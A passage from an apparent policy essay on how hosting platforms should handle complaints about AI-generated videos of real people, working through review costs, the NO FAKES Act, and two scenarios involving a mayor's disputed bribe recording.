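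These cases were selected because they are failures, so they don't show how long the average complainant waits. In them, both speakers and victims suffer when nobody examines the video, which weakens the idea that hosts must choose which group to protect. If a large host received 10,000 complaints a day about realistic videos of real people, and each took ten minutes to review, the work would take about 1,670 hours a day, or roughly 210 people on eight-hour shifts. A company of Meta's size can afford this, but a small forum may need outside help.

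Whether a host should hide a video before reviewing it depends on the type of complaint. The coalition letter in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Outlines Serious Concerns with the NO FAKES Act* contrasts the bill with targeted rules against AI-generated intimate images. Hiding first is reasonable for those images, even if some are hidden by mistake. For political video, a person should review the video before the host removes it, and a temporary label can reduce the harm in the meantime.

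### The mayor clip as a leaked recording

The mayor's office complains that the post shows a meeting that never happened and attaches an airline record for the date in the caption. The host confirms the sender's identity, saves the file and classifies the complaint as an accusation of crime. Within hours, it labels the clip "disputed" and stops recommending it. It also asks the poster for the original file and checks for watermarks.

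The poster doesn't reply. A watermark identifies the generator, and the provider finds a matching request in its log. The host can now remove the post with some confidence, since the caption calls the footage a leak and the watermark and log show that the scene was generated. The host searches for copies and finds 40. It removes reposts that present the bribe as real, but leaves up the comedian's labelled sketch and a news report about the hoax.

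The builder can complain separately and shouldn't have to wait for the mayor. The host could have followed the same steps if the builder had complained first.

### The mayor calls genuine footage fake

Now suppose the builder really filmed the bribe and posted the recording anonymously. The mayor had already enrolled in likeness detection, which flags the upload as a match. The mayor sends the same complaint, but this time without an airline record. The host finds no watermark, and the provider finds no matching request. These results don't prove that the recording is genuine, but the mayor hasn't offered evidence that it's fake. The host should leave the video up, perhaps with a link to the mayor's denial, and shouldn't label it "AI-generated".

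The builder might help by privately sending the original file, with the camera's signed record if one exists. But a frightened witness may not answer. Under the English procedure, the website would then have to remove a genuine recording to keep its defence. A host elsewhere shouldn't treat silence as proof of fabrication when the video accuses an official of misconduct. It should look for other evidence and give the poster a way to respond without revealing their name to the mayor.

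Sometimes the host will remove the recording by mistake. If the builder later loses the phone, the copy the host saved when the complaint arrived could be the best surviving evidence of the bribe.
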